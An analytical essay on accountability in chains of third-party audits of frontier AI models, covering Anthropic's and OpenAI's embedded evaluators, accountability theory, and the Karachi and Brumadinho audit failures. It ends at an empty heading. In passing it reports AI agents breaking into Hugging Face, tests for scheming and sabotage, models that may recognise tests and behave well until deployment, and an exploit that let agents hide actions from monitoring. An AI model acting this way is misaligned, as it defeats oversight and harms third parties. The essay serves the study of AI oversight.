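# Accountability in Chains of Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models

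## What a chain of audits is and who now audits frontier models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The company that trains it, the developer, knows far more about it than anyone else, including the governments and customers who have to decide whether to trust it. Third-party audits are meant to narrow that gap. An outside organisation tests the developer's safety claims, using access to the model and sometimes to internal records and staff, and reports what it finds. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside researchers work on their premises.

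These arrangements usually involve several outside organisations, each assessing its own part of the problem. A regulator or customer mostly wants one answer about the whole model, so somebody has to combine the findings. If the answer turns out to be wrong, it should be possible to find out whose assessment failed.

### Audit, evaluation, attestation, assurance

In an evaluation, a team gives a model one or more tests, for example in virology, and measures how it does. An audit starts from a claim, meaning one bounded statement about a model, system or practice, and ends with a conclusion about whether the claim holds. The claim might be that a developer's safeguards block the requests that its own safety policy forbids. Evaluations can supply evidence for an audit, but so can source code, interviews or records of past incidents.

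An attestation is a signed statement in which a named party vouches for one or more claims. Assurance is the confidence that a reader can justifiably place in an audit's conclusion, and it depends on what the auditor could see and test. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to grade it. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive its auditor.

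The companies use looser language. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or add evidence to them. Three rather different activities fall under that heading:

- Independent evaluation, where outside teams apply their own methods and arrive at their own claim.
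- Methodology review, where outsiders check OpenAI's methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, when it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by further training. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to run that experiment themselves.
- Expert probing, where specialists try the model on scenarios of their own and fill in surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

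Outsiders can reach their own conclusions through independent evaluation or methodology review, but mostly can't through expert probing, because the scores go into an assessment that OpenAI writes.

Confusingly, "attestation" can also mean a signed statement in which a developer vouches for itself. In the agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, OpenAI attests by formally confirming something that an OpenAI employee told Apollo's staff.

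### Three shapes of chain

An audit chain is a set of audits in which at least one auditor's conclusion depends on another auditor's work. This can happen in three ways.

Auditors can work in parallel on different parts of the subject, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began measuring the model on its suite of software tasks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo tested the same model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Neither result depended on the other. Parallel audits like these become a chain only when somebody issues a conclusion that relies on both.

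Alternatively, a lead auditor plans the engagement, contributing auditors examine their parts and report to it, and the lead auditor issues the overall conclusion under its own name. The lead auditor relies on the others' work by design. Financial auditors use this arrangement for corporate groups, where a different firm may audit a foreign subsidiary.

A chain can also form when a later auditor reviews an earlier auditor's report, methods and perhaps working papers. The gpt-oss reviewers were checking OpenAI's own experiments, so there was only one layer of outside scrutiny, though such a review is easy to mistake for a chain. It would have been a chain if a second biosecurity laboratory had rechecked the reviewers' conclusions.

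A combined report does not necessarily come from a chain of audits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined several developers, prepared a private report for each, and then wrote a public report, with the developers approving which confidential information it could disclose. METR did all the synthesis itself, so a reader who doubts the result knows to ask METR.

### Why one auditor is rarely enough

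The simplest reason is that the relevant skills belong to different professions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, wet-lab planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. People who can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work are not necessarily good at breaking into networks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Examples include whether the developer's monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Checking these is governance work that can't be done with a benchmark.

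The volume of material is a problem too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had a total of six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. More people or more time would have helped, but one small nonprofit can't always supply them.

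Serious auditing requires access to secrets, and each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks, which is an argument for using a few trusted auditors. But confidentiality also leads developers to give each auditor only what its own part requires. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from its closest outside evaluators, because they may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic is walled off from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions seem reasonable, but they mean that one auditor often can't examine the evidence behind another's finding, even when both work on the same model.

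### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's reasoning is that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to outsiders, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four things Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs:

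- expertise, including the ability to notice when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned;
- financial and operational independence from the company;
- access that extends past the model to how the company trained it and how its safeguards work;
- freedom to publish.

In practice, evaluators get quite different amounts of the last two. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access.

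METR is the only auditor in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, plans to evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. It is not in the top tier, but it is unclear which other tier it is in.

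The difference between METR's position and SecureBio's affects what each could sign. An organisation that reviews a chapter can say whether the chapter's conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but it is much less able to confirm that the experiments happened as described or that the developer left nothing out. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's own report, so this is another case of an outside organisation checking a developer, not one auditor checking another.

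Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Probably the most important difference is that banks do not choose their supervisors, while Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their reviewers. NDTV reports that choice as one of the concerns about independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced four assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes their remits at length, and two of the assessors have published their own terms.

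- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their overseers, that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they will see relevant code, datasets and training results and can query intermediate versions of models, though only for agreed models and periods.
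- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run it sets its own priorities. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a further METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, as settled. OpenAI's own wording is that the parties have preliminarily agreed to it and still have to agree on the scope.
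- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an early December start and access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff it sends. The two also intend a broader follow-up in early 2027.
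- Goodfire will apply interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal computations, to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience.

Apollo's remit is the closest of these to an audit as defined above, because it covers claims that the evidence could disprove. Goodfire's is the furthest from one. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but helping a developer debug its training is useful engineering rather than an audit, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

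Most of the public argument has been about access. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards might be a fair reason to start small, but the access is still not employee-like, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

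thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which seems a more serious problem for an audit chain. Even if all four assessors did excellent work, the gap would remain because it is outside everyone's remit. Such gaps are the characteristic weakness of parallel audits, whereas a lead auditor would at least be responsible for noticing them.

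An auditor's name is a poor guide to how much assurance its audit provides, as METR's work at both companies shows. METR has something close to an employee's view of Anthropic, but its view of OpenAI is limited to one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is less than METR envisaged in its own proposal. Reassuring METR reports on the two developers would therefore deserve different amounts of confidence, even if the same people wrote both with the same care.

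### Who puts the reports together

It is unclear whether either company has asked anyone to combine its assessors' reports. The announcements suggest the reports will be separate, with two from Apollo, one from Transluce, and METR publishing its own risk assessments of Anthropic. Transluce's terms don't mention a lead auditor, but they provide for its complete, unredacted findings to go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee also receives the other assessors' full findings, it could compare them. But it would do so from inside the organisation under audit, without having planned the work or tested anything itself.

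The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also sends the reports to a board committee. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. It is voluntary, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its clauses. Each company commits to four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
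2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether those same controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and from the external auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

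A company can satisfy the third item with a single auditor. The clauses don't require a combined conclusion or specify how several auditors should divide the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, leaving the companies to develop standards among themselves.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set deadlines. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies were to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. CNA does not name any auditors.

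The description of the auditor's role changed slightly between September and December. The Accord has the auditor assess whether a company's controls work, while the December statement has it monitor the safety of models, which sounds broader and more continuous. OpenAI regards its embedded assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord. A six-week pilot fits the September wording reasonably well, as an assessment of one part of the controls, but is harder to see as ongoing monitoring of model safety.

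### A running example

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model and engages a lead auditor, who divides the work among three contributing auditors. A cyber evaluator measures how well the model finds and exploits software flaws. A biosecurity evaluator measures how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. A security tester tries to break into the systems that hold the model's weights. These are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. All three auditors report results within the limits set by the developer's safety policy. The lead auditor combines the results and signs a final attestation that the model meets the policy, and the developer releases the model.

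A few weeks later, it emerges that the biosecurity evaluator tested checkpoint A, a checkpoint being a version of the model saved at some point in its training. The developer then trained the model further and released checkpoint B, the version now in use.

The example is invented, but the conditions for it are common. OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR specified that it had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, while Apollo's comparison included pre-release checkpoints. Early versions are worth testing. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. As auditors test more of the training process, they will handle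 more checkpoints, and there will be more opportunities for this mistake.

In the example, the final attestation covers checkpoint B, but the biosecurity evaluator tested only checkpoint A. The evaluator's result may be correct for checkpoint A, and checkpoint B may not be dangerous. The extra training may have made the model more helpful to a would-be weapon maker, less helpful, or not meaningfully different, but nobody has measured its effect. The cyber and security findings are unaffected.

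Each party can defend what it did. The biosecurity evaluator tested the model it received. The developer supplied the newest checkpoint available that week and may have mentioned later that training was continuing. The lead auditor relied on a competent report from a specialist it had good reason to trust, and that report referred throughout to "the model".

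## What makes an auditor answerable

The evaluator, the developer and the lead auditor each have a defence, but nothing in the example obliges them to give it to anyone. Accountability would create that obligation. In political science, the word can mean a specific kind of relationship, and that meaning is more useful for an audit chain than the everyday one, which is often just behaving responsibly.

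### Bovens's definition

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a way to check whether a given European Union official or agency was accountable at all, but the definition is not specific to governments.

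A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a manager or a journalist. It can judge an actor it didn't hire, as a disciplinary tribunal does with a doctor. This matters for auditors of AI models because the developer usually hires them, but the people who most need their explanations are outside the company.

Some details of the definition also affect auditors:

- The obligation to explain can be formal, informal or self-imposed. An auditor could therefore be accountable even if no law requires the audit, as long as it can't walk away when the questions start.
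- Consequences have to be possible, but they don't have to happen. For Bovens this possibility is the difference between offering information and being held to account. Bad publicity can be enough, and somebody other than the forum can impose the penalty. A national audit office, for example, often exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it.
- The account comes after the conduct. Telling an evaluator in advance what to test is a way of controlling it, though an evaluator that expects questions later will probably work differently from the start.

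An auditor may also answer to several forums that judge it by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. In the running example, the lead auditor will mostly want to know whether the biosecurity evaluator covered the agreed scope, while other biologists will care more about the quality of the experiments.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and independence

People often use these words as if they meant accountability, but an auditor can have any one of them without being accountable.

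Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes responsibility, which means contributing to an outcome, from accountability, which means having to answer for the outcome or face sanctions for it. The engineer who sent checkpoint A to the biosecurity evaluator contributed to the mistake. If nobody outside the company can question her, she is partly responsible for the mistake but not accountable to any outside forum.

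Liability is a legal matter, usually about who has to pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on liability overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility, including answerability. For example, even if a contract capped the damages an auditor owes at its fee, a professional tribunal could still make the auditor explain itself and bar it from further work.

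Transparency gives a forum the information it needs, but Bovens doesn't think transparency is enough for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An evaluator could publish every transcript from its tests and then ignore all questions about them.

An auditor can be independent, meaning free from undue pressure, and still be almost entirely unaccountable. For example, a university laboratory that takes no money from developers could announce that a model is safe and refuse to discuss how it knows. Much of the debate about AI auditors concerns their independence from developers. That is a serious issue, but fixing it would not settle whom the auditors have to answer to.

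### Five conditions for one contribution

Bovens's definition describes a relationship between two parties. In an audit chain, it also matters whether each auditor is answerable for its own part of the work. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, list what accountability requires in systems that combine technology and organisations: identifiable actors, ways to question them, possible consequences, and records that make actions and justifications traceable.

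The conditions for an audit contribution follow fairly directly. There has to be an actor, so the work needs an identifiable author. The author has to explain its conduct, so it must be clear what it undertook to establish, and it must have kept its evidence. The forum has to question and judge the work, which it can't do properly without seeing that evidence. And something has to be able to follow from the judgement. Each condition causes its own trouble when it is missing:

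1. **An identifiable author.** Suppose the lead auditor merges all three reports into one text. A reader who doubts the biosecurity result then doesn't know whom to ask. An organisation's name may not be enough either, if a subcontractor did the work.
2. **A bounded claim.** The biosecurity report referred to "the model". Its author can say that this meant checkpoint A, the lead auditor can say that it understood checkpoint B, and neither is clearly wrong. A forum can't judge whether a claim was justified until it knows what the claim was.
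3. **Retained evidence.** An evaluator that has deleted its transcripts can only offer its recollection. A forum would have trouble distinguishing careful work from careless work, or from work that never happened.
4. **A forum able to see that evidence.** If a confidentiality agreement keeps the transcripts from everyone who might ask about them, the forum has to take the evaluator's answers on trust. The evidence doesn't have to be public, since a regulator could inspect it under a duty of secrecy.
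5. **A possible consequence.** Without one, the evaluator can treat a question as a request for a favour. For frontier AI auditors, the main consequences at the moment seem to be damage to their reputation and the loss of future access to models. Developers control that access, so the party best placed to punish an auditor is often the one it audits.

These conditions don't test the quality of the work, since a sloppy evaluator could meet all of them and get caught, while an excellent one could fail them all. In the running example, the biosecurity evaluator's contribution has an author and may have good records, but it does not meet the bounded-claim condition, and it is unclear whether anyone beyond the lead auditor could see the records.

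### The problem of many hands

An older objection to the whole project comes from Thompson (1980), who argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions, because so many officials contribute in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, where teams build separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware.

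*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning makes the problem of many hands worse. One group may define the task, another trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Many systems also include a pre-trained model that many other people helped build. Auditors add to the number of people involved.

Spelled out, the argument that nobody is to blame goes roughly like this:

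1. Many parties contributed to the outcome.
2. None of them controlled it.
3. It is unfair to blame a party for an outcome it did not control.
4. So it is unfair to blame any of them.

Many parties contributed to the outcome, but how many depends on how one describes it. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, it may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm", but it is much easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, many people helped to produce whatever checkpoint B can do, but only a few had anything to do with an attestation that covered a checkpoint nobody had tested for biological risk. Cooper and colleagues also regard tracing harms through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that people can address.

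The claim that nobody had control looks false for that narrower outcome, because each party could probably have prevented the mistake on its own. The evaluator could have put the checkpoint's identifier on the first page of its report. The developer could have told everyone clearly that training had resumed. The lead auditor could have compared the tested version with the release version before signing.

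The evaluator might reply that any other evaluator would have done the same. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause. If the excuse works for one evaluator, it works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for anything that someone else would also have done. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been sufficient.

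The principle that blame requires control is harder to reject, and Thompson keeps a version of it. He holds people responsible for what they cause by acts or omissions, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, but he interprets both excuses narrowly. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular one. Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so a lead auditor that never checked the version has a weak excuse. The evaluator has a better one if nobody told it that a later version was coming. Officials who plead compulsion usually mean that they disliked their options. A lead auditor under pressure from a release date could still have signed a statement that limited the biosecurity finding to checkpoint A.

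The most useful reply is that roles can carry duties. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but Thompson argues that one may still cite his failures as a major cause if he neglected his duty. If checking versions is part of the lead auditor's job, then failing to check is a fault even if checkpoint B turns out to be harmless, and nobody has to show that the lead auditor controlled what the model did after release.

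Thompson concedes that even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the harm may still be far larger than anything those individuals did. For example, a missing identifier would look trivial beside a biological attack. His answer is to assign responsibility for the future as well as blame for the past, by naming overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame next time. The overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, but these qualities tend to conflict because people often learn how an organisation works by getting close to its insiders. Thompson also notes the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of many hands.

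Preventing future failures still requires finding out who did what. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for declining to assign individual blame. The commission found that agencies had failed to share information but did not identify the people responsible, which left reformers unsure which jobs to redesign. An incident report that attributed a failure to "poor coordination between auditors" would have the same defect.

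Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for everything, or judge each person on their own contribution. He thinks judging individuals is the fairest way to assign blame and punishment, and that collective blame suits only special cases such as small cabinets. For an outsider holding a final attestation, starting with the lead auditor is probably more practical, because the lead auditor should know who did what. If the rules dividing responsibility provide for it, the lead auditor could answer first, with each contributing auditor still answerable for its own part.

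### Ali Enterprises, Karachi, 2012

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including health and safety. Much of the available detail comes from Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. The group later joined a complaint against the certifier, so it is not a neutral source.

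Four organisations had a role in the certification. Social Accountability International created the standard, and a related body accredited the firms that certify factories. One of those firms, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA never visited the factory and left the inspections to RI&CA, a subcontractor without its own accreditation. According to a news article archived by News Sniffer, RINA dealt with the local inspector by telephone or at meetings outside Pakistan.

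A federal report on the fire found locked exits on the second floor and no fire alarms. Each organisation then pointed to somebody else. The standard-setter and the accreditation body said that RINA was "solely responsible" for decisions at the factory. RINA blamed the government for not following up on inspections. It also said that the factory's owner was responsible first, and the local authorities second, for enforcing workplace safety, and that its own activity did not contribute to the fire. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory fire in Karachi, Pakistan*, KiK, a German retailer that bought from the factory, said that an independent auditor had visited four times until no fire-safety problems remained, and that KiK had placed its orders in good faith.

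Subcontracting weakened the first condition, an identifiable author. RINA's name was on the certificate, so people knew whom to ask, but if Clean Clothes Campaign is right, RINA knew the building only second-hand. The clearer failure was that no outside forum could see the evidence. When labour groups asked for the audit reports, the organisations involved refused, citing confidentiality. Clean Clothes Campaign says RINA later refused again.

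The reports would have helped test RINA's main defence. RINA (2018) says that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, and that evidence collected after the fire suggests it had since stopped complying. This resembles the biosecurity evaluator's defence that its result was correct for checkpoint A. RINA's defence could be true, but a worker quoted by Clean Clothes Campaign said that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors visited, which would mean the inspectors had seen a staged factory. Detailed inspection notes might show whether anyone tried the exits or looked for alarms. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the factory changed or the audit was poor.

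Few consequences followed. RINA suspended its SA8000 auditing in Pakistan, and the standard's governing organisations banned subcontracting there. In 2018 survivors and campaigners complained to the Italian National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, according to OECD Watch. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have led to payments to the families. The office then recommended a "humanitarian gesture", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* (2020). RINA (2021) promised to implement the proposed measures "as far as possible". The office was a real forum by Bovens's definition because it could ask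 questions and publish a judgement, but it could only recommend a remedy.

The cause of the fire is a separate dispute. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting it deliberately. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objects that blocked doors, barred windows and poor auditing caused the victims' deaths. The court and the campaign could both be right, because arson would explain how the fire began but not why so many people could not get out. Nobody knows how much a better audit would have changed, since the owners might have fixed the exits or might have kept operating without a certificate.

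### Brumadinho, Brazil, 2019

In January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, a Brazilian company. TÜV SÜD, a German certification group, had declared the dam stable in September 2018, after another engineering firm, Tractebel, had been reluctant to certify it. Brazilian prosecutors charged Vale and TÜV SÜD in 2020, alleging that they had concealed the dam's true condition.

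Authorship was much less of a problem here than in Karachi, because an identifiable firm had declared a particular dam stable on a particular date. The weakness was that the forum could see too little and the client controlled the consequences. A regulator that receives only a signed declaration doesn't learn that another firm hesitated, or why. And when the client chooses who signs, a firm that hesitates risks losing the work to one that doesn't, so auditors can be penalised for caution.

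The order of events does not prove that Vale went looking for a more compliant auditor. Vale's motives are disputed, as is whether TÜV SÜD's engineers believed their declaration was justified, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. But even if the declaration was sincere, the earlier auditor's refusal would still be missing from it. Suppose the biosecurity evaluator in the running example had declined to sign because the checkpoint was out of date, and the developer had replaced the evaluator with a firm that was willing to sign. The final attestation would name the new firm, and unless somebody had a duty to disclose the refusal, readers would have no reason to ask about the original evaluator.

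## What a single auditor's claim must contain

In the running example, the biosecurity evaluator could have avoided the ambiguity about checkpoints by stating exactly what it vouched for, claim by claim. A whole report is too coarse a unit because one finding may come from months of experiments and another from a short interview. If each claim stands alone, a forum can reject the finding from the interview without rejecting the rest of the auditor's work.

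### The parts of a claim

An answerable claim starts with the exact version and configuration that the auditor tested, because the findings may not hold for another version. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming, recommended against deploying the model, and later compared that checkpoint with the version Anthropic released. The released version schemed half as often when testers gave it no goal and no nudge, but the rate did not change significantly when they nudged it strongly towards a goal. Apollo remained uncertain whether its recommendation had been adequate or overly cautious.

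The configuration includes the model's tools, settings and safeguards. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, some evaluators switch off the standard safeguards to measure a model's baseline behaviour. Their results describe a system quite different from the product customers use. A label like "checkpoint A" is reliable only if the developer is honest and keeps careful records, though a cryptographic fingerprint can tie the label to an exact file.

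The claim must next state a proposition that evidence could disprove. "We assessed biological risk" only describes an activity. The claim also needs criteria that determine which results would count against the proposition, and a bad criterion can ruin a careful test. Anthropic's example, reported by Ryan, is a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in a crisis. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to define their own criteria instead of validating the company's. An auditor that borrows a limit from the developer's policy should say so, because it is then vouching for compliance with the policy and not for the policy itself.

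The auditor also has to describe its method and access, since even a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can change a result. The assurance level summarises how much confidence the method and access justify. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1, their lowest level, as the peak of current practice. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, so an auditor who claims either level this year would need to explain how it was reached.

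The remaining parts are the exclusions, the period of validity, the evidence and the signatory. Readers need to know what evidence the auditor kept, who can inspect it, and whether anything is missing from the public version. METR handled this well in its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had worse terms when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. An organisation and the person who led the work should both sign the claim, which should also name any subcontractor.

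### "We found no evidence" and "there is none"

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research reported that it found no evidence that the model was riskier than the baselines it had tested. This could easily be shortened to "Apollo found that Sol is safe", but Apollo did not make that claim.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So if a model passes 300 tests, an auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only misbehavior rates above about 1%. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, and if people used it a million times a day, it would misbehave about 10,000 times a day.

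A clean result also means little if the test would have missed the problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model schemes, and the test has no false positives. If the test detects half of all scheming models, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to about 5%. If it detects 90% of them, the estimate falls to about 1%. An auditor should therefore give evidence that its test works, such as results from running it on a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

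Both calculations assume that models behave in tests roughly as they do in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test settings. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well until deployment. Tests can also understate how well models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test was for, yet respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where their absolute scores were inaccurate.

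An auditor can sometimes say that something is absent, for example after checking every account on a complete list of people with access to a server. This is hardly ever possible for model behaviour, because nobody can test the model in every situation it might encounter.

### Apollo's principles and its four claims

Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework for assessments that are based on claims and reported publicly, on 30 September 2026. A post the next day argued that every safety case must make four claims about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues had already sketched how a developer might construct one.

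The four claims in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, about whether models subvert their overseers, each need a different kind of evidence:

- The claim about training incentives concerns a cause, so Apollo needs training data and records of what OpenAI rewarded, as well as the finished model.
- The claim that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion already includes the limits of the tests, so it is the easiest to word honestly, although "strong" needs a definition.
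- The claim about internal use is one of absence, and Apollo would need to know how much of that use its records cover.
- The claim about detectable reasoning depends on what the monitors would do in a case that may never have occurred.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectability, because clean logs prove little if OpenAI's monitors can't recognise subversive reasoning. The METR and Redwood review gives a reason to worry about this, since according to CNA it found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

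Apollo's claims also define what it is not answerable for. If a model deletes a customer's files through incompetence, that isn't subversion, and Apollo didn't undertake to look for it. METR's remit at OpenAI specifies where it looks but not what it looks for, which is probably better for discovering failures that nobody anticipated. But outsiders can't know what METR will vouch for until it writes its conclusions, whereas they can already check Apollo's reports against four sentences.

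Apollo's publication terms, which thezvi quotes, cover several of the other parts. Apollo's reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. Apollo can include information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

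A well-defined claim can still be too narrow if the developer has to agree to every claim, because the developer can then keep awkward questions out of the assessment without interfering with any answer. Mikita Balesni, first author on the 2024 safety-case paper, later worked at OpenAI. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he recalls outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements to access and scope. Auditors should at least list the claims they asked to test but could not.

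### Standards and reporting templates

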